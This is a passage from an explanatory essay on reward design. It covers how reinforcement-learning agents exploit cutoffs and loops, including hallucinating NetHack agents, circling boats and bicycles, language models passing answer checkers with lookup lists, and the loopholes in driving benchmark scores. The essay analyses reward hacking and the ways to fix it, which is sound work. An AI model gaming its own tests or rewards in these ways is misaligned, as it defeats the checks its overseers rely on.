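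A loose rule can also go unexploited for years. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 experiment with NetHack, a dungeon game. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives between levels 4 and 9. The reward function checked only whether an Oracle symbol was next to the player.

An agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to find the Oracle in NetHack succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far better than earlier agents, but it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the rule counted this as a success because it didn't test the dungeon level or whether the player was hallucinating.

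Earlier agents had trained on the same rule without finding this trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agent found it because it explored more effectively. A rule that has caused no trouble with weak agents may therefore still reward behavior the designer didn't intend, and better agents are more likely to find that behavior.

A Minecraft agent described in the same collection earned rewards for crafting items, and the reward function detected crafting by checking the player's inventory. The agent could make an item appear there without crafting it by clicking the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was unusable, so the agent never learned to make the tools that depended on it.

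### Answer checkers for language models

The same problem affects language models trained with automatic checkers. A checker that passes or fails each answer is a rule with two regions, and the passing region includes every answer that satisfies its tests.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies puzzles in which the model must infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for every train in the examples, so a list of the trains and their directions also passes. Models trained with this checker stopped looking for rules and wrote these lists instead.

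The paper also tests a stricter check, which rewrites the puzzle in a logically equivalent form and requires the same answer to work there. A real rule passes this check, but a list tied to the original trains fails. In controlled experiments, training with the simple checker produced the shortcut, and training with the stricter one eliminated it. This is more direct evidence than the robot and game anecdotes, because the experiments compare training with and without the missing test.

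Ordinary programming errors can create similar regions. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examines checkers for maths answers, computer code and requests to other software. Realistic bugs let families of wrong answers pass, and simple search methods found and exploited them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a language-model experiment in which the checker's reward rose during training while the share of correct answers fell.

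### Spotting a test that isn't there

Readable rewards are supposed to let people catch such problems early. This works best when the fault is in a test the tree already contains. One of Kalra and Brown's trees, for the video game Beam Rider, had a test that gave no reward after the player hit an enemy ship. The tree had apparently learned to treat the yellow flash from a hit as bad, because losing a life also produces a yellow flash. Agents trained on it moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Anyone who looks at what that test separates can see the mistake before training.

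A reader inspecting a tree can easily overlook a missing test. A program could list the open sides of each high-reward region, which for the car's best leaf would give seven free features and three open ends. But the list wouldn't show which ones matter, so the reader would still have to know the task. A good tree for the maze can ignore velocity because it is irrelevant there, but ignoring vertical velocity in LunarLander led to crashes.

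The experiments give only limited evidence that readers would find a missing test. Kalra and Brown knew what to look for because they knew the intended reward and had chosen a task where half of it was unlikely to show up in the data. They also had only two features to check. Bewley and Lecue diagnosed their failures after seeing agents misbehave. Neither team studied whether someone who didn't know the answer could find the missing test in advance.

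The Lego case suggests that knowing the task isn't always enough either. The rule was one line long, and its designers had even written down the assumption that failed. They surely knew that a brick can be turned over, but they didn't test for it.

Charts of a tree can hide gaps too. Bewley and Lecue draw a tree's regions as coloured rectangles on a chart of two features. Where regions overlap because they differ in some third feature, the chart averages their colours, giving more weight to regions with more recorded steps. A region with few recorded steps therefore barely affects the colour, even if it gives the highest reward.

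Adding tests bounds a region on more sides but makes the tree harder to read. In a task based on images of handwritten digits, Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how a tree only four tests deep sorted its inputs. Bounding a region at both ends of all ten of the car's features would take a path of 20 tests.

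## Rewards for crossing a cutoff, collected again and again

A region can be exactly the right size and still cause trouble if the reward comes from entering it. The original gap rule is state-based: it pays the car 10 for every step it spends at 30 m or more. A designer who thinks of 30 m as a milestone might write an entry-based rule instead, which pays 10 each time the gap grows from below 30 m to 30 m or more:

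R(s, s′) = B · 1[s outside the region] · 1[s′ inside the region]

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and B is the payment. Without discounting, the return is B times the number of entries, and time spent inside the region no longer counts. Compare two cars that start just short of the cutoff and drive for 100 steps, ignoring progress:

| Behaviour | State-based rule | Entry-based rule |
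|---|---|---|
| Cross once and stay | 1,000 | 10 |
| Alternate between 29.5 m and 30.5 m | 500 | 500 |

The alternating car loses half the available reward under the state-based rule. Under the entry-based rule, it loses no reward by dropping back below 30 m, and it can only collect the reward again by doing so.

### When looping beats finishing

Most tasks also offer a reward for finishing, and designers may hope that it will draw the agent onwards. Suppose each entry pays 5 and a loop out of the region and back takes 10 steps. Finishing takes 50 steps, pays 100 and ends the episode. If the first entry payment comes immediately, the two plans are worth:

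Looping forever = 5 + 5γ¹⁰ + 5γ²⁰ + … = 5 / (1 − γ¹⁰)

Finishing = 100 · γ⁵⁰

| Discount factor γ | Looping | Finishing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 | 8 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 52 | 61 | Finish |
| 0.995 | 102 | 78 | Loop |
| 0.999 | 502 | 95 | Loop |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 adds 17 to the value of finishing, which can never exceed 100, but nearly doubles the value of looping, which has no upper limit as γ approaches 1. So the more far-sighted agent loops. A very short-sighted agent also loops, because a prize 50 steps away is worth little to it. Finishing is the better plan only when γ is between about 0.965 and 0.992.

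A designer who tests the reward at γ = 0.99 and later raises γ to help the agent plan ahead could therefore create the exploit without changing the reward function. A larger prize helps, but it would have to exceed 131 at γ = 0.995 and 528 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, 20 entries earn as much as the prize, so looping earns more than the prize in any episode longer than about 200 steps.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

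The classic case is in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Randløv's *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998) describes the balancing task on its own. At each step the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling, so it had no reward to collect by riding in circles. It took about 500 falls on average to learn to balance for 1,000 seconds.

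Randløv and Alstrøm added a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning, to help the agent learn to ride to the goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In their first experiments, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but was not penalised for driving away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that the reward function was at fault: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

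Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to a goal a kilometre away, and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns about 1,000. On a circle with a radius of 30 m, the bicycle gets about 60 m closer during half of each lap and 60 m further away during the other half. Each lap earns 60, so 17 laps earn more than reaching the goal, and the agent can keep circling. If the agent lost 1 for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

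The missing penalty may not fully explain the circling. Under these assumptions, riding straight earns about three times as much reward per metre as circling, so an agent that favours early rewards should head for the goal. Risk may also have contributed. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a bicycle that earns extra reward for balancing may circle forever if turning towards the goal is risky, and the accumulated balancing reward can outweigh the reward for arriving. The balancing reward is state-based, so rewarding time spent in a region doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish either.

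The bicycle's reward also shows how a reward tree could reward loops without an explicit rule for entering a region. A tree can test a feature that describes change, such as whether the distance to the goal is shrinking. If the "yes" leaf gives a reward of 1 and the "no" leaf gives 0, an agent can keep collecting reward by approaching the goal, retreating and approaching again until the episode ends.

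### Enemies that heal and targets that return

Dharna and colleagues recount a similar exploit in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles in StarCraft II. The agents earned reward for reducing an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies regain their shields over time, and the agents lost no reward when this happened. The agents learned to spare enemies they could have destroyed, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, supplied the account for the 2026 collection.

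The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course. Because the targets reappear, an agent in a 2016 experiment could keep scoring by circling a lagoon and timing each lap to hit the same three as they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

An obvious remedy is to give the reward for each crossing only once. Na and Lee's Ant robot, for example, received a reward of 50 only the first time it passed each distance marker. The agent then needs a record of the rewards it has already received. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to it will have different values. The program also has to detect repeat crossings.

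That second requirement caused a problem in a 2024 project on the video game Pokémon Red, also described by Dharna and colleagues. To encourage exploration, Whidden gave the agent a reward whenever the screen differed from every stored screen by more than a threshold, then stored the new screen. The agent left the starting room as intended but soon got stuck in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and characters. The animations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent earned more reward by standing there than by travelling. Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

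Designers can also penalise repetition directly. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains language-model agents to use software tools, sets the reward for an episode to 0 if the agent makes the same call four or more times. This removes the reward for simple repetition, but the rule has its own cutoff, and an agent can avoid the penalty by stopping at three calls. Partial credit for an unfinished task depends on the share of required actions matched and never exceeds 0.3. The reward for completing the task is up to 1, minus 0.02 for each step after the twelfth. This length penalty cannot reduce the reward below 0.3, a floor reached at 47 steps. At that point, the reward for completing the task is no higher than the reward for matching all the required actions without finishing.

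### Payments that cancel around a loop

A more general solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation. Each step then adds this payment to the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for moving to a higher potential and penalizes it for moving back. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues contrast this with direct shaping, which gives the potential itself as reward at every step instead of rewarding improvement.

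For a reward made of regions, the designer can choose one potential per region. Let Φ be 5 inside the target region and 0 outside, with γ = 0.99:

| Step | Added payment |
|---|---|
| Outside to inside | 0.99 × 5 − 0 = 4.95 |
| Inside to inside | 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 |
| Inside to outside | 0.99 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Outside to outside | 0 |

The small charge for staying inside looks odd, but it makes the discounted sum come out right. Suppose the agent enters, stays for four more steps and leaves. Its payments add up to:

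4.95 − 0.05 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) − 5 × 0.99⁵ = 0

The total is zero however long the visit lasts. If this payment replaces the 5 for each entry in the earlier example, looping earns nothing, so finishing is the better plan at every discount factor.

The same cancellation happens with any number of regions. When we add up the discounted payments over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

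Total added payment = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total shaping reward depends only on the potentials of the first and last states. If the potential is bounded, the last state's discounted term approaches zero as an endless task goes on. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change because it depends only on where the agent started.

Ng and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal with the added payments is also optimal without them, and vice versa. The reason is that the payments change the value of each action in the same way:

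Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Q is the value of an action under the original reward, and Q′ is its value after shaping. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a situation by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that this relation between Q and Q′ holds for any policy, not just the best one, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also show that an extra reward for moving between states is safe in every environment only if it is a potential difference. Any other kind can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the environment that rules this out. Without discounting, for example, a milestone reward for entering a region, with no penalty for leaving, would be safe if every policy were certain to enter it exactly once, because the reward would add the same amount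 to every return.

If the episode ends while the agent is inside the region and the program applies no final correction, the agent keeps the 4.95 without any penalty for staying or leaving. It may then rush to end the episode there. Setting the potential after the end to zero fixes this, because the final step's reward then includes a penalty of 5.

### Faults that shaping preserves

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward function, even if that function contains mistakes. If the gap rule rewards a fast car for following at an unsafe 30 m, the best policy still keeps the car at that cutoff after shaping. If the rewarded region includes a car parked half a kilometre behind, parking there still earns 10 per step.

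The same applies to loops. If a designer keeps the reward of 5 for each entry, adding a potential doesn't change how much better looping is than finishing. The potential has to replace the faulty reward. In CoastRunners, adding a potential for progress around the course would leave the best policy unchanged, because the boat would still get points for hitting targets.

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates and receives no extra rewards. The potential therefore works like a first guess about which situations are valuable, which saves time if it is good and can be corrected by experience if it is bad.

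Klassen describes one of the tests by Ng and colleagues, in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags on a grid, in order, and then reach a goal. One potential depended only on n, the number of subgoals completed so far:

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 at the first flag and by another 8 at each later one. The state records which flags the agent has already collected, so the agent can't collect one twice. Ng and colleagues found that well-chosen potentials could shorten learning substantially.

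A potential that is constant within each region still gives a car at 12 m no guidance. To provide it, the designer needs more regions or a potential that rises gradually with the gap, and the theorem allows both.

### Ending an episode early, or never

Some cutoffs end the episode instead of changing the reward. The simulated walker in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, has to start again if its torso drops below 0.7 m or tilts by more than 36 degrees. Such a rule affects the agent's incentives even if it carries no penalty of its own, because ending the episode removes all the rewards and penalties that would have come later.

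*ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive fast, sets out how this enters the calculation when a collision ends the episode. A common learning method updates its estimate of an action's value towards this target:

y = r + γ · (1 − c) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, and c is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. A collision removes the second term, so the learned value includes no rewards from after the crash. This penalizes the agent if those rewards would have been positive overall, but lets it avoid them by crashing if they would have been negative.

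Suppose a car receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its destination 50 steps away, with γ = 0.99. The discounted return for driving there is −39.5. If crashing gives a reward of −20 and ends the episode, the best policy is to crash at once. The designer can prevent this with a crash penalty of more than 39.5, but a longer or slower trip would require a larger penalty.

Positive rewards create the opposite problem. A car that earns 1 per step while it stays on the road can collect a discounted total of up to 100 at γ = 0.99, so the reward for arriving must exceed 100 to give it a reason to arrive. At γ = 0.995, that reward must exceed 200. This is why Bewley and colleagues used negative rewards for their landing task.

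An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect of ending an episode early. A human expert could halt the agent when it was about to make a mistake, and training was supposed to reduce these interventions while keeping the agent close to its earlier policy. The researchers set the reward for interventions to zero but let each one end the episode. The agent still learned to avoid interventions because they cut off its later rewards, and in doing so it abandoned the earlier policy and largely stopped succeeding at its task.

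Their remedy is to treat the stop as a truncation. The episode still ends, but the update includes the estimated value of the next situation, as if the agent had carried on. If that value is −39.5 in the driving example, the crash is worth −20 − 0.99 × 39.5 = −59.1 instead of −20, so it no longer offers an escape. The estimate may be poor, though, because the agent never experiences what follows.

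Removing a termination cutoff can allow behaviour that the cutoff had prevented. Dharna and colleagues explain that walking robots usually have a minimum torso height partly because a fallen robot would otherwise thrash on the ground and accumulate energy penalties, which obscure the value of its earlier steps. Batra and colleagues removed this cutoff in a 2024 experiment that rewarded variety in how often each foot touched the ground. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor.

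## Cutoffs in driving rewards

Traffic law has many cutoffs, such as speed limits, lane edges and red lights. Engineers add others for things the law leaves vague. For example, they set a minimum time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and heading. They also cap acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), since both make passengers uncomfortable.

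Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest safety term as a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. A near miss therefore scores the same as a drive with plenty of room, so some designers add a penalty whenever time to collision falls below a threshold. This penalty can be constant or grow as the time shrinks, but both versions jump at the threshold. Other terms in the review penalise speeding, or give a reward for staying in the lane or for covering 40% and 60% of the route. Many use the road's speed limit as the target speed, regardless of traffic or weather.

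### Two benchmark scores as trees

Researchers compare driving software on benchmarks such as nuPlan and NAVSIM, which use scenes recorded on real roads. In nuPlan, the software controls a simulated car for 15 seconds. In NAVSIM, it commits to a single four-second plan at the start of the scene.

Some developers also optimise these scores directly. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the winner of that year's challenge learned to predict the parts of the score for many candidate plans, then chose a plan by combining these predictions with a measure of how humanlike each plan was. It scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for a standard system that imitates human drivers and 94.8 for the human drivers.

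The NAVSIM score for a scene is:

score = collision × road × (5 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 2 · comfort) / 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the cutoffs. Only progress is graded. It is the distance covered, divided by what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover, with a cap at 1. Writing P for progress, the tree is:

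```
At-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle?
├─ yes → 0
└─ no  → Does any corner of the car leave the drivable area?
         ├─ yes → 0
         └─ no  → Does time to collision stay above 0.9 s?
                  ├─ yes → Does the car keep every comfort limit?
                  │        ├─ yes → (7 + 5P) / 12
                  │        └─ no  → (5 + 5P) / 12
                  └─ no  → Does the car keep every comfort limit?
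                           ├─ yes → (2 + 5P) / 12
                           └─ no  → 5P / 12
```

One at-fault collision with a static object, such as a traffic cone, halves the result. With full progress, the last four leaves have values of 1, 0.83, 0.58 and 0.42.

nuPlan's score has the same form with more tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) sets out which parts are pass-or-fail, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives several of the cutoffs. S stands for speed compliance, which is 1 up to the speed limit and falls towards 0 as the violation grows:

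```
At-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle?
├─ yes → 0
└─ no  → Does the car leave the drivable area?
         ├─ yes → 0
         └─ no  → Does it drive more than 6 m in oncoming traffic?
                  ├─ yes → 0
                  └─ no  → Does it miss the minimum progress?
                           ├─ yes → 0
                           └─ no  → (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16
```

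T is 1 if time to collision stays above 0.95 s, and C is 1 if the car stays within every comfort limit. Each is 0 otherwise, so the last leaf splits into four, one for each combination of T and C, as in NAVSIM. Hitting one static object halves the score, and so does driving 2 to 6 m in oncoming traffic.

Some papers, such as *ReactDrive* (2026), still use the original NAVSIM formula. A second version also multiplies the score by tests for driving direction and traffic lights. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), its weighted sum gives progress and time to collision weights of 5 each, and lane keeping and two comfort measures weights of 2 each. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that the software gets a 1 on any test where the recorded human driver scored 0. This protects software from labelling errors, but it also removes the cutoff wherever the human actually broke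 the rule. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a pass rate to nuPlan, which is the share of scenes in which every core part of the score is above 0.5.

### What the cutoffs allow on the road

An optimiser that cares only about these scores has something to gain beside each cutoff:

| Cutoff | Gain from stopping just inside it | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, 0.9 or 0.95 s | Later braking, so more progress | Closing in on a queue before slowing |
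| Braking, 4.05 m/s² | Later braking, so more progress | A hard stop at every queue |
| Sideways acceleration, 4.89 m/s² | Less slowing for bends | 56 km/h round a bend of 50 m radius, at half the force of gravity |
| Edge of the drivable area | A shorter line through a bend | A tyre a centimetre from the kerb |
| 2 m in oncoming traffic (nuPlan) | Passing an obstacle without waiting | A short swing across the centre line |
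| Minimum progress (nuPlan) | Keeping the points for speed, comfort and time to collision | Creeping forward just far enough to count |
| Speed limit (nuPlan) | The most progress without a speed penalty | Driving at the full limit in rain or fog |

The braking and time-to-collision cutoffs work together. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue, brakes at a steady rate a and stops m metres short. At speed v, it still has v²/2a + m metres to the queue, so its time to collision is:

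time to collision = v / 2a + m / v

The time to collision is smallest when v = √(2am), where it equals √(2m/a). To keep it above 0.9 s, the car must stop at least 0.405a metres short. The comfort test allows braking at up to 4.05 m/s², which makes this distance 1.64 m. Ignoring the limits on jerk, a car doing 54 km/h can hold its speed until it is 29 m from the queue, brake at the limit, stop 1.6 m from the last bumper and still pass both tests. A driver who brakes at a gentler 2 m/s² would start braking 57 m away.

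Neither tree tests the gap to the car in front. If two cars travel 5 m apart at 30 m/s, the headway is a sixth of a second, but the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. The 30 m rule does guarantee a one-second headway at that speed. Abouelazm and colleagues report the argument that time to collision is preferable because a low value always signals an emergency, while a short gap may not. However, the time-to-collision test penalizes tailgating only when the car in front brakes during the scene.

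Dauner and colleagues reimplemented the oncoming-traffic test to measure distance over one-second windows, with a cutoff of 2 m. A car moving at less than 2 m/s could therefore stay in the oncoming lane for the whole scene without losing any points.

The original NAVSIM score has no test for speeding or traffic lights, though Dauner and colleagues tried both. The speed test had technical problems or little effect, and the traffic-light labels often wrongly showed the human driver running a red light. Leaving out faulty tests is sensible, but it means a car that speeds or runs a red light can still reach the top-scoring region.

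In both scores, comfort carries 2 points and progress carries 5, so a planner also gains by breaking a comfort limit if doing so raises progress by more than 0.4. The first breach loses the comfort points for the whole scene, so further harsh braking carries no added penalty. Time to collision carries as many points as progress, so breaking that cutoff to gain progress can at best leave the score unchanged. In terms of the earlier distinction, the planner can trade comfort for progress, while time to collision works as a limit, provided the planner knows what the other cars will do.

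### Multiplying pass-or-fail tests

The tests at the top of both trees multiply everything below them, so failing one makes the whole score zero. *Driving on Registers* (2026) contrasts these tests with the added terms, which allow a compromise between goals such as comfort and progress.

A plan that puts one corner of the car a centimetre over the edge of the road therefore scores the same as a plan that hits a pedestrian. Once a plan has failed, limiting the damage does not raise its score. Among plans that pass, a centimetre of clearance scores the same as a metre.

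When a reward multiplies test scores together, an agent that always fails one test gets zero reward however well it does on the others, so it has no signal for improving on them. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps a penalty factor above zero if an agent early in training can't avoid triggering it.

A zero also sounds more forbidding than it is. Suppose a cautious plan passes every NAVSIM test with a progress of 0.6, and a bolder one would have a progress of 0.9:

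cautious = (7 + 5 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.83

bold = (7 + 5 × 0.9) / 12 = 0.96

If the bold plan has a probability q of failing a multiplied test, its expected score is 0.96 × (1 − q). This is higher than the cautious plan's score whenever q is below 13%, so a planner that maximises expected score would accept up to a 13% risk of hitting a pedestrian for 0.3 more progress. A plan that fails the test scores zero however bad the outcome, so a multiplied test is a strict limit only when the planner is certain of the result.

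nuPlan's minimum progress adds an odd incentive. If a cone blocks the road and the car waits, the car scores 0. If it drives through the cone and goes on to make full progress, it scores 0.34, even after losing the points for time to collision: half of (5 + 4 + 2) / 16. Under NAVSIM, which has no minimum progress, waiting would be the better choice.

### A collision penalty that is too small

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked whether published reward functions penalized collisions heavily enough. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information. They were able to do the necessary calculations for nine of the ten reward functions.

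The audit compares a car that stays parked, one that reaches its destination, and one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than the parked car.

A simple reward shows how this happens. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10 km trip, pays a penalty X for crashing and gets nothing for staying parked:

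| Trip | X = 3 | X = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 2 | −95 |
| Arrive | 10 | 10 |

With X = 3, half a trip is worth more than the penalty, so the crash beats staying parked. Raising X to 100 corrects the order, but the reward still tolerates a great deal of crashing. Driving and parking are equally good when the chance of a crash is 9.5% per trip:

0.905 × 10 + 0.095 × (−95) ≈ 0

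This is one crash per 100 km, counting the half-trips that end in a crash. Under such a reward, the minimum acceptable distance per crash is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. For the reward to rule out any driver who crashes more than once in 100,000 km, the penalty would have to equal the reward for 100,000 km of progress.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine functions and compared it with American crash statistics. Even under the strictest function, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still break even. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the sober rate by 37, but an error in it is unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference. One of the nine functions came from a racing game and shouldn't have to meet road standards.

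In all nine cases, then, the collision penalty is small enough for other rewards to outweigh it. A practical reason for keeping it small is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

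However, in the same audit, Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. They suggest this may be because designers work by trial and error, watching the agent and changing the reward when they notice anything disastrous. All eight teams that described their design process had worked this way. In the audit's one example of a learned loophole, which was mild, a simulated racing car stuck to the centre of the track because its reward favoured that, although a better racing line would leave the centre.

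These findings are compatible because the reward functions that rank a crash above staying parked still give the highest return for arriving. An agent that can arrive has no reason to crash. The faulty ranking matters when arriving is impossible or very slow. In an example from Abouelazm and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the road, and the agent may drive into it to escape the penalties for waiting, like the earlier car that crashed to avoid 50 steps at −1 each. A designer who tunes the reward only on clear roads would miss this problem. Knox and colleagues also point out this risk of tuning by trial and error.

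The benchmark scores do no better on the same test. In a NAVSIM scene that begins at a standstill, staying put without incident earns 7/12, or 0.58, and a flawless drive earns 1. Driving therefore has the higher expected score as long as the crash risk is below 42%. In nuPlan, staying put and crashing both score 0 if the human driver moved on, so driving with any chance of success has a higher expected score than waiting. This matters when developers train on the scores, but hardly matters when they only use them to rank finished software.

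### Recent agents with simple rewards

CaRL, the agent that Jaeger and colleagues trained, has a reward built around one quantity, the percentage of the route covered in each step:

reward = route covered × (product of penalty factors) − T

T is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or for running a red light. For driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator, the rules are:

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
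| Collision or red light | Episode ends, T = 1 |
| Off the road, no full stop at a stop sign, more than 30 m off the route, or stuck for over 90 seconds | Episode ends, T = 0 |
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Factor 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | Factor falls steadily from 1 to 0 at the lane marking |
| Above the speed limit | Factor falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h |
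| Predicted collision within 1 second | Factor 0.5 |
| Breaking k of six comfort limits | Factor 1 − k/12 |

The speed rule has no jump, but the best speed on a clear road is still exactly the limit. In a 50 km/h zone, driving at 51 km/h loses 12.5% of the reward for that stretch and saves only 2% of the time. Below the limit, driving faster increases the agent's discounted return because the remaining reward comes sooner.

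The comfort limits in CARLA are so wide that they hardly constrain the car. They allow braking at 20 m/s², which is about five times nuPlan's limit and more than any ordinary car can achieve. Jaeger and colleagues had no human data for CARLA's vehicles and chose limits that the agent could stay within. They warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

This reward fails the audit's first test because a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while staying parked earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an agent early in training wouldn't score lower for starting to drive. They compared their trained agent with Roach, an earlier agent that they retrained. Their agent still had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles, and its driving score was 64 out of 100, against Roach's 22. Crashing halfway forfeits the other 50 points, which the agent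 could go on to earn on most routes.

Roach's reward has more parts, including one that rewards the car at each step for matching a rule-based target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Some agents learned to wait through the green light too, because in CARLA the next red comes quickly and lasts a long time. Most stopped doing this with more training, but a fully trained agent still slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. This is the kind of cutoff exploit that the audit didn't find in earlier work. CaRL's reward prevents it, because a car can earn at most 100 points on a route and gets none for waiting.

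A simple reward can also leave gaps. nuPlan's scenes run for 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, and after that a crash barely reduces the total reward. Agents trained without a correction drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a small reward for every step survived, so a car that crashed after finishing its route would lose the reward for the remaining steps.

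They also trained a version on nuPlan's own trade-offs, with twice as much data. Its score in replayed traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9, and its comfort result rose from 89 to 97. The result for avoiding collisions hardly changed, going from 97.4 to 97.2. In CARLA, the same kind of reward made agents worse, because a stationary car already gets 11 of the 16 points, those for speed, comfort and time to collision.

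Gigaflow (2025) instead trains its agents by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars, and each car gets randomly chosen weights for the parts of its reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that Gigaflow trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The same paper trained other self-play agents on a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. These agents almost never caused a crash among copies of themselves but did worse among rule-based cars. The difference was larger when the reward also included terms for comfort and lane position.

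Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and found a cutoff exploit. Their reward penalised a car for touching a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through the red light without a penalty. The team inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others came from a mismatch between the training and test rules for cars that had already crossed the line. The team proposes an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself on red.

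The penalties varied from car to car, so the same experiment also shows how behaviour depends on their size. The weight on hitting the road border ranged from 0 to 1. Cars with low weights hit it more often, but above about 0.25 a higher weight made no further difference, as expected once a penalty outweighs anything the car could gain. Of the collisions, 49% involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1, compared with the 19% expected if weight had no effect.

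### Whether agents gather at the cutoffs

Based on how the rewards are calculated, we would expect agents to cluster beside speed, gap or comfort cutoffs, but this prediction is untested for driving. None of these studies measures how often agents drive within a narrow band beside such a cutoff.

Some results suggest this. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison on nuPlan, human drivers scored 95.9 for speed compliance, lower than almost all the software, because people often drive slightly above the limit. A rule-based planner whose highest target speed is exactly the limit scored 99.8. But these scores are averages, so they don't show whether a car drives right at the limit or well below it.

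Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures on another benchmark, Waymax. In 18% of them, the car had driven too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car was driving along the edge, turned away too sharply and hit the edge with its rear. The reward penalised contact with the border and had no separate penalty for coming close, although it did reward staying near the lane centre. Such failures could result from thin margins or from poor control. The researchers also shifted the highest-reward position in the lane by up to 30 cm either way, and the cars' positions clustered closely around it. Agents can evidently position themselves that precisely, at least where the reward rises gradually towards a peak.

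Even if a study measured a cluster of accelerations just below a cutoff, the penalty might not be the cause. In the Tartu experiment, the comfort penalty starts at 3 m/s², and the agents can request only 0, 1.33, 2.67 or 4 m/s² of acceleration or braking. Many would probably choose 2.67, just below the cutoff, but with so few options, choices would cluster there even without the penalty.

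## Bunching at cutoffs set by institutions

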